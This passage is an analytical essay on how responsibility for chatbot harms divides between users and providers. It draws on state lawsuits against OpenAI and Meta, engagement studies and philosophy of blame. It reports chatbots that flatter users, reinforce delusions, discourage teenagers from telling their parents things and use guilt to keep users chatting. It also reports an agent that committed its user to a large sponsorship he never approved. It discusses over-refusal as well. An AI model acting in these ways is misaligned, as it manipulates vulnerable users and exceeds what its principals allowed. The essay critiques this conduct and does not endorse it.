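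In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots. As the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) recounts, the rulebook authorised the chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and eleven other companies about such conversations. Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine, called the passages a mistake and removed them.

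The rulebook shows that people at Meta considered this behaviour and allowed it, but not why. The company could therefore hardly claim to have been surprised by a child's prompts. Reuters separately reported, from unnamed sources, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. In January 2026 Reuters described messages filed in New Mexico's suit against Meta. In them, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

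### What the states allege against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and made it seem compassionate so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Bernard and Hendrix add that the states cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers, and accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents the same things.

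These are all allegations. The states may not need to prove a commercial motive, since a company can break consumer protection law by misleading people about a dangerous product, whatever its reasons for making it dangerous. Proof that OpenAI had sacrificed safety to increase use would still make its assurances look worse and could raise the penalties.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had released a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Fortune notes that the alleged incidents may all predate that version. It also notes that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Adding a safeguard later doesn't prove that the company could have built it sooner, but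 it does make it harder to argue that the safeguard was impractical.

In its lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety despite warnings from inside and outside the company. PPC Land describes the sycophancy in the complaint as "a designed feature of GPT-4o". OpenAI says instead that it intended the April update to have a warm personality and that the flattery was a side effect.

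### Whether designing for engagement hurts people

The allegations depend on the assumption that features which keep people using a chatbot also harm them. The largest direct test is a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, one more engaging than the other, expecting that a humanlike voice might make people more dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

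That second result doesn't show that heavy use made anyone worse off. The researchers assigned the chatbot's voice but not how long people used it, and people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. The study also counts slightly against the idea that a more engaging style is harmful in itself.

Experiments on narrower tactics have found clearer effects. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Around 40 percent of the replies used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. When the researchers tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults, some of the tactics made people chat up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Similarly, participants in the sycophancy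 experiment by Cheng and colleagues gave better ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a relationship.

People also return to products more than they would like to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some of about 2,000 smartphone users to cut their screen time and let others set their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of social media use. The figure may differ for chatbots, which people also use for work, but it suggests that a provider can't assume every returning user is satisfied.

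These experiments show that a feature can increase use without benefiting the user, so a provider that measures only use can't tell whether it is doing harm. None of them shows that a retention target causes psychosis or suicide.

### Knowledge, control and benefit

Suppose a gym's treadmills slow down when a runner's heart rate becomes dangerous. Members tend to cancel their memberships when this interrupts their runs, so the owner switches the feature off. A man with a weak heart then sets a high speed and collapses. The owner says the treadmill only ran at the speed the man chose.

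A provider decides how its model will respond to a suicidal message, much as a treadmill's owner might decide what the machine will do when a runner's heart rate rises, even though the runner chose the speed. The result depends on both the user's choice and the provider's.

An owner who controlled the feature but had no way of knowing what it did might have made only an honest mistake in switching it off, and would be much less to blame. One who had read the manual would know that some members would eventually be in danger, even without knowing which ones. A provider is usually in the same position. OpenAI can estimate how many users will have a crisis tonight, though it can't predict which ones. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recognises that a model can do harm by "simply following user or developer instructions". A company that has identified this danger can't excuse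 the harm just by pointing to the user's instruction.

Who benefits also matters, because people can often justify a risk by what the person bearing it stands to gain. A doctor may prescribe a drug with serious side effects because it could help the same patient recover. The gym owner can't use that justification, because the owner kept the memberships while the runners bore the danger. Profit alone doesn't make a company responsible for every injury, since gyms also profit from safe treadmills.

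A provider could fairly answer that its users gain too, since the people who tested HH preferred it and most of those who enjoy a warm chatbot come to no harm. That makes the choice less selfish than the gym owner's. But the people who enjoy the warmth are mostly not the few who get hurt, and a company can't assume that those few would accept the trade-off, which they may not even know about.

So a provider that knowingly weakened a safeguard to keep people using the product can't truthfully say that the user alone shaped the output. The user may still be at fault, just as the man on the treadmill would be if his doctor had told him not to run.

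### Removing a safeguard, never building one and tuning one

A company that removes a working safeguard has shown that it could provide one. It presumably had a reason for building the safeguard, so it cannot easily plead ignorance. But a company may remove safeguards for reasons other than keeping users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while testing experimental models, some of which then attacked another company, Hugging Face. Testers may need to see what a model can do without its safeguards. The alleged wrong in that case is poor containment, and no outside user ordered the attack.

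Never building a safeguard is harder to judge, because almost every product lacks some conceivable protection. The accuser has to show that the company knew of the danger and had a workable remedy. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025 comes close to meeting that standard, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October 2025. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, had found years earlier that its technology sometimes gave disturbing guidance on suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests involved an older model, but they make it hard to argue that nobody had thought of the problem.

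A company that never built a protection and one that built it and later weakened it should both be judged by what they knew and could have done at the time. Judging the first more kindly would give companies a reason not to build protections.

Many safeguards also refuse far too many requests, and a company that corrects this has a good reason to loosen them. To see how to tell when it has gone too far, suppose 1,000 conversations mention suicide and 20 of them ask for a method.

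| Rule | Requests for methods refused | Other conversations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 20 | 980 |
| Moderate rule | 18 | 42 |
| Loose rule | 10 | 10 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the moderate one lets 938 more people talk and lets through two more requests for methods, a gain of 469 conversations for each dangerous answer. Moving from the moderate rule to the loose one adds only 32 conversations and lets through eight more requests, a gain of four conversations for each dangerous answer. Both steps could raise retention, but only the first is easy to defend on behalf of users.

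### Good reasons to loosen safeguards

Refusals can leave people without the help they need. Someone who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may not try again. The February 2025 Model Spec sensibly treats changing the subject out of discomfort as a violation. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts when people were asked about suicide. Those studies involved human questioners, not chatbots, but they give OpenAI a reasonable basis for telling its model to stay in the conversation. OpenAI also says it works with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries.

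Adults also have a claim to frank and dark material. A novelist may need a convincing suicide scene, and a widow may want to talk about death without a hotline number in every reply. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued about Replika, an app for making AI friends that used the company's technology. Some thought it too risky, and others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. Stricter rules can also hurt people who have come to depend on a chatbot. Some users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* pointed out that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

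Better protection often means more surveillance. A provider has to scan and store private conversations to notice that someone is becoming suicidal over several weeks. An alert to parents might save one teenager's life, but if another teenager has been confiding about abuse at home, it might reveal this to the abuser.

Retention can be a sign of quality, as when people return to a good doctor. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company watches whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A safeguard that drives people to a less careful chatbot may also leave them worse off than a weaker one they accept.

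These are strong reasons for letting a chatbot talk about suicide, write grim fiction or speak warmly. They don't justify everything that keeps people talking. ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam Raine to hide the evidence from his family, but a chatbot can listen to a boy in despair without doing that.

### Telling a good reason from a commercial one

Since both kinds of reason can lead to the same change, a court would have to look at how the company made its decision. The tests it ran beforehand are the best place to start. A company worried about abandoning people in distress would measure whether the new rule helped them. If the company measured only ratings and daily use, it would struggle to claim later that it was trying to help those people.

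Known error rates matter because they help establish what the company knew and when. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had responded as desired in only 27 percent of conversations suggesting psychosis or mania, and that an update had raised the figure to 92 percent. If documents showed that OpenAI had known the lower figure for months and delayed the update to protect engagement, the excuse would be very hard to defend. If OpenAI fixed the problem soon after measuring it, the same figures would be evidence of care.

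The alternatives a company rejected can reveal just as much about its motives. OpenAI could have kept a sympathetic tone while blocking all discussion of methods, or applied stricter rules only to teenagers. Records showing that it tried these options and they failed would support its good faith, while records showing that they worked but reduced use would undermine it. Proof that Meta's managers turned down a parental control because it would reduce use would likewise count against Meta.

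OpenAI's record is mixed when safety conflicts with keeping people using the product. It withdrew HH, which its testers had liked, and made GPT-5 less validating, which some users resented. Then, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. That same month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had reduced the serious mental health risks. Whether the reduced risk was the real reason or a pretext depends on what the company's tests showed at the time.

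On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena demands documents on how the company keeps users engaged, treats minors and handles sycophancy.

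## How moral responsibility divides between user and provider

The fourth premise, that the user's choice relieves the provider of responsibility, is both a moral and a legal claim. Whether it holds morally depends on what makes someone deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). One common account of control, from the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, is that the person could have done otherwise. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody switched the labels has control but lacks knowledge. Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault, as with a driver who never checks his brakes.

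With a chatbot, the user controls his requests and the provider controls how the model tends to respond. A user who plans to stalk someone knows his plan, and the provider can test how often its model would help such people. Each can therefore have the control and knowledge needed for moral responsibility, the user for making the request and the provider for releasing a system that would grant it.

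A company's knowledge may be scattered among its staff. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because the evidence did not show that the danger had been obvious to senior staff. A provider may be in a similar position if a filter flags a conversation and nobody reads the alert, but not knowing is a weak moral excuse for whoever decided that the alerts would go unread.

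### The assumption of a fixed sum

The fourth premise usually relies on an unstated assumption that the user's and the provider's shares of responsibility always add up to 100 percent. If they did, assigning more blame to the user would reduce the provider's share by the same amount.

The assumption that blame is a fixed amount to be divided probably comes from compensation. Nobody can be compensated twice for the same $1 million loss, so whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe. Blame has no such limit, and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that involving more wrongdoers does not make any of them less blameworthy.

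Suppose a landlord ignores a gas leak for weeks. A tenant who can smell the gas lights a cigarette anyway, and the explosion injures a neighbour. Now suppose a spark from a refrigerator sets off the gas instead. The landlord did the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases, so it is hard to see why the tenant's recklessness should make the landlord less blameworthy.

Another person's part can still matter indirectly. If the gas escaped only because the tenant also hammered on a worn pipe, the landlord contributed less to the explosion than if the pipe had failed by itself. The tenant's guilt doesn't explain this difference, because the landlord would also have contributed less if frost had damaged the pipe.

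*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) describes as natural the view that each member of a group is responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, and calls this the dilution principle. Applied to blame, the principle has the odd consequence that a murderer could halve his guilt by recruiting an equally active accomplice.

People still often reason as if blaming one party more means blaming another less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. In one story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the user about 50 points on average. Other participants read a version that described the AI as two parts, a language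 model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. They gave the user 28 points on average, although he did the same thing in both versions.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100 percent of the fault among a victim, a company, a user and the AI. The participants then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share went up.

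Three participants first divided blame for a leaked manuscript identically: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. All three then reassigned the AI's share. One gave it all to the company, and another split it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45, though nobody's conduct had changed. Participants had to make the shares total 100, so the study can't show that people think of blame this way unprompted. But juries that apportion fault must do the same, and the result suggests that blaming "the AI" can leave the victim worse off.

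### When another person's choice breaks the chain

The premise doesn't depend on responsibility being a fixed sum if free choices play a special role in causation. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of that idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of responsibility. The rule applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation and is not working with the first.

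This view has a lot in its favour. If a library lends out a chemistry textbook and a reader uses it to make poison, most people blame only the reader. Treating his decision as just another effect of the loan would treat him as if he had no choice. Under this view, people can also teach, lend and sell things without answering for everything that others decide to do with them.

Britain's House of Lords relied on the rule in 2007, in the case of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the user's voluntary, informed decision meant the supplier had not caused his death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange example of someone choosing freely.

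If the allegations are true, Terry Harwood easily passes Hart and Honoré's test, as do adults who had Grok undress a colleague. Frederick Riehl doesn't, because he chose to ask about a lawsuit but did not choose the false accusation of embezzlement. Adam Raine's age and distress made his choices less than fully free, even if he had thought about them. Stein-Erik Soelberg was not informed if he acted on delusions, whether or not ChatGPT had strengthened them. The accused Florida gunman is a harder case. If ChatGPT only gave him facts, the attack was his own intervention, but if it helped persuade him that violence was necessary, it contributed to the choice that is supposed to break the causal chain.

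Even when a user passes the test, the provider may still be responsible. Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be responsible for carelessly giving a wrongdoer an opportunity, like a decorator who leaves a customer's house unlocked so that a thief gets in. A provider that offers an image editor with no protection against abuse is more like the decorator than the library.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred the principle that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the causal connection, even if it is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to an English murder case. A man called Field secretly drugged a man who had named him in his will, made the victim doubt his own sanity, and then encouraged him to drink whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but Field had spent months making him more likely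 to accept it. The allegations about chatbots and delusions resemble this case more than they resemble the library loan, but there is a very large difference because Field meant to kill.

Feinberg's principle also needs a limit. A kitchen knife maker can expect some stabbings without being to blame for them, because it cannot practically make a knife that cuts meat but not people. A foreseeable harm counts against a provider when the provider could reasonably have prevented it.

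### Helping without sharing the purpose

Someone who contributes to another person's wrongdoing is complicit in it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher's summary of work by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, expresses their account of a helper's blame as a formula:

$$CB=(RF\times BF\times CF)+(RF\times SP)$$

*BF* is how bad the main wrong is, *CF* is how much the helper contributed, and *SP* is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *RF* is the helper's own responsibility, which depends on factors such as whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew they were contributing. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an *RF* of zero and so deserves no blame. A provider that does not share an abusive user's purpose has an *SP* of zero but can still be blameworthy, because the first half of the formula does not include *SP*.

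Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula is useful because it does not subtract anything for the main wrongdoer's guilt. A more wicked user therefore does not make the provider less complicit.

Providers often add that the user would have found another system anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner asked how a person can be implicated in a wrong that was going to happen regardless. One answer is that a person can contribute to how a wrong happens without affecting whether it happens. A getaway driver has helped with a robbery even if three other drivers wanted the job. The availability of other systems matters more when a provider is deciding which safeguards to build, since a safeguard that only sends abusers elsewhere prevents less harm.

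### Whether tools are neutral

The excuse's third premise is that supplying a neutral tool makes the supplier innocent. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has argued that tools are neutral because values belong to people. A knife can slice bread or kill, and nothing about the knife determines which.

Langdon Winner argued against this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Its design suited large farms and made their way of farming much cheaper than others. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade, though Winner didn't claim that anyone had plotted this.

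Pitt is right that the harvester had no aims, but its design still favoured some people over others, as Winner argues. A chatbot is even less like a knife than the harvester is, because its provider trained it to give some replies and refuse others.

A supplier's responsibility depends more on what it knew and what precautions it took than on whether its tool was neutral, though both sides in the chatbot cases tend to give neutrality more weight than it deserves. A crowbar is about as neutral as a tool can be, yet someone who lends one to a neighbour he knows is on his way to a burglary is still to blame. Selling a lock pick to a locksmith is not wrong, even though the tool is designed to open locks without a key.

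### Mirrors, bartenders and ghostwriters

People who call a chatbot a mirror usually mean that it contributes nothing of its own. That is true of an ordinary mirror, which reflects everyone's light by the same rule, so its maker isn't to blame if someone dislikes their reflection. A provider that trains a chatbot to flatter people is more like a clothes shop that installs mirrors that make customers look slimmer. The customers still supply what the mirrors show, but the shop is responsible for the distortion, especially if it wanted to sell more clothes.

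ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, was the chatbot that came closest to a mirror. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in the user's sentence, changing "my" to "your", and returning the result as a question or remark. It had no store of facts or advice, so nearly all the content came from the user. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. His design had created the impression that somebody was listening. If that impression had hurt someone, he would have been partly responsible, and more so after he had seen its effect.

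A bartender who keeps serving a customer whose judgement is visibly failing is partly responsible for the tenth whisky, even though the customer ordered it. If the customer had bought a bottle while sober and drunk it at home, the seller would normally be blameless, because he had no chance to notice the problem. A chatbot's provider does have that chance, because its software processes every message, although the software will wrongly flag some novelists as people in crisis.

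A client who reads and signs a ghostwritten text is fully responsible for publishing it, even though the ghostwriter composed all of it, because the client approved it. If the ghostwriter invents a rival's love affair and sends the manuscript to the printer before the client has seen it, the client never approved the lie. Most chatbot users can read a reply before using it, like the client who signs. People who tagged Grok on X could not check the pictures it generated first, because Grok posted them publicly.

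Suppose a patient mistakenly tells his therapist that his sister is poisoning him, and the therapist agrees at every session. The therapist has added no new claim, but the patient trusts her judgement, so her agreement gives him another reason to believe it. A parrot could repeat the same words harmlessly, because nobody takes a parrot's agreement as evidence. A reply that someone trusts can therefore do harm even if everything in it came from the user.

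A general-purpose chatbot's provider could fairly argue that it has never accepted a therapist's professional duties, so it may owe its users less than a therapist owes clients. But many people treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence, and training that rewards agreement makes the chatbot agree more often without making its agreement better informed.

### Whose reflection the output is

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the comparison differently in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She argues that today's AI systems have no minds and reflect human thought as recorded in past writing and images. The reflection is uneven because the systems tend to strengthen whatever is most common in the data.

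On this account, ChatGPT's output mostly reflects other people. The user's prompt affects which part of the human record appears, but the user did not write that record.

The output also draws on the words of people in the training data, which counts against the claim that it only reflects the user but doesn't move the blame to those people. Someone who posted a cruel joke in 2011 had no control over a chatbot built a decade later and no reason to expect one. The provider did have control, since it selected the data and decided through further training which patterns to strengthen or suppress. It could reply that any system trained on human writing will reproduce some of its ugliness. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but the provider still chose where to deploy the system, including whether to offer it to children.

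### Credit for the good outputs

If users are entirely responsible for harmful outputs, they should also get full credit for brilliant ones, but in practice people rarely treat the two alike. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who write with AI help are open to blame for bad results but do not deserve corresponding praise for good ones. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes this as "losing on both sides". Workers can lose credit once the AI's help becomes visible, even if they fully understand and stand behind the result, according to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026). They then have little reason to be honest about using AI.

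A provider exploits this asymmetry between credit and blame if it advertises what its model can write and then attributes the harmful writing to users. But the asymmetry is not always unfair, because praise for an essay usually rewards skill and effort, whereas an author can deserve blame merely for failing to check it. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay containing an invented quotation deserves little praise for the prose but much blame for the quotation. The student's loss of credit suggests that the system contributed a great deal, but it doesn't show that the provider did anything wrong.

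### Tracing the decisions behind an output

Three proposals from 2026 try to divide responsibility by examining the human decisions behind an output. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) sorts these decisions into five layers: choosing what the system optimises for, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterwards. The user writes the prompt and shares the duty to watch for harm. A person's responsibility at each layer depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

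Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, and a developer likewise shapes the odds of each reply. This is a good answer to a provider that says nobody chose the harmful words.

Hilbert's emphasis on intention is less convincing. A developer who intends to build a popular chatbot does not intend a suicide, and Hilbert judges such cases partly by what the developer should have known, which is a test of carelessness. His division of liability into proportional shares suits compensation, but dividing blame that way would again treat it as a fixed sum, so that more for the user meant less for the provider.

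In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) examines the interaction one step at a time. If the user controls every step, as with a calculator, the AI is a pure tool. In joint planning, the user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the user does it. In autonomous drift, the AI pursues something that no user approved.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao would check the log for any sign that Heyneman had approved such a payment, because a general request for access doesn't make the sponsorship his choice.

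When a companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm without being asked, Yao classes the behavior as drift and holds the developer liable. Real conversations may be harder to classify. If a user brings up suicide and the chatbot's replies make things worse, both the user and the chatbot have shaped the conversation.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses evidence from a system's design to trace fault to developers, deployers and users. It treats the system's goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for care. In one example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the AI launches other programs that copy protected material on a large scale. The system's design could show who was able to prevent the copying. But a model's ability to predict a harm doesn't prove that anyone at the company foresaw it.

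Responsibility is harder to trace on Character.AI, because one user may write the character that another user talks to. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and found no consensus about who was responsible for unwanted replies. Some people blamed the company, some the character's creator, and others whoever was chatting. Some creators took their characters offline to rework them, while others warned that they did not fully control what a character might say. Reddit posters may not be typical users, and even a consensus would not prove who was to blame. But the disagreement makes it harder for a provider to claim that its users generally accept responsibility for what a chatbot says.

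### Whether blaming providers denies users a choice

Critics of provider liability object that adult users can decide what to ask and what to believe, and that blaming a company for their decisions seems to deny this.

The objection is weaker because blame is not a fixed sum, so blaming the provider does not mean partly excusing the user. People can hold a stalker fully responsible and still ask why a chatbot wrote false reports for him. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, a human hacked bank accounts on an AI's instructions. Participants gave the human about 87 points of blame and the AI about 57. The total is well over 100, so blaming the AI did not require them to treat the human as under its control.

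The objection is more persuasive when only a competent adult is at risk. If he asks for a frank account of the dangers of climbing alone, gets one and later falls, the provider has respected his choice. The provider is blameless because it did nothing wrong, not because his choice excused a wrong.

Respect for people's choices also gives providers a reason to be careful. People choose better with accurate information and honest disagreement, so a chatbot that says whatever keeps users talking makes their choices less their own. Some users, such as a 14-year-old or a man having a psychotic episode, are less able to choose, and saying so does not insult them. After he recovers, the man may himself ask why the chatbot agreed with him.
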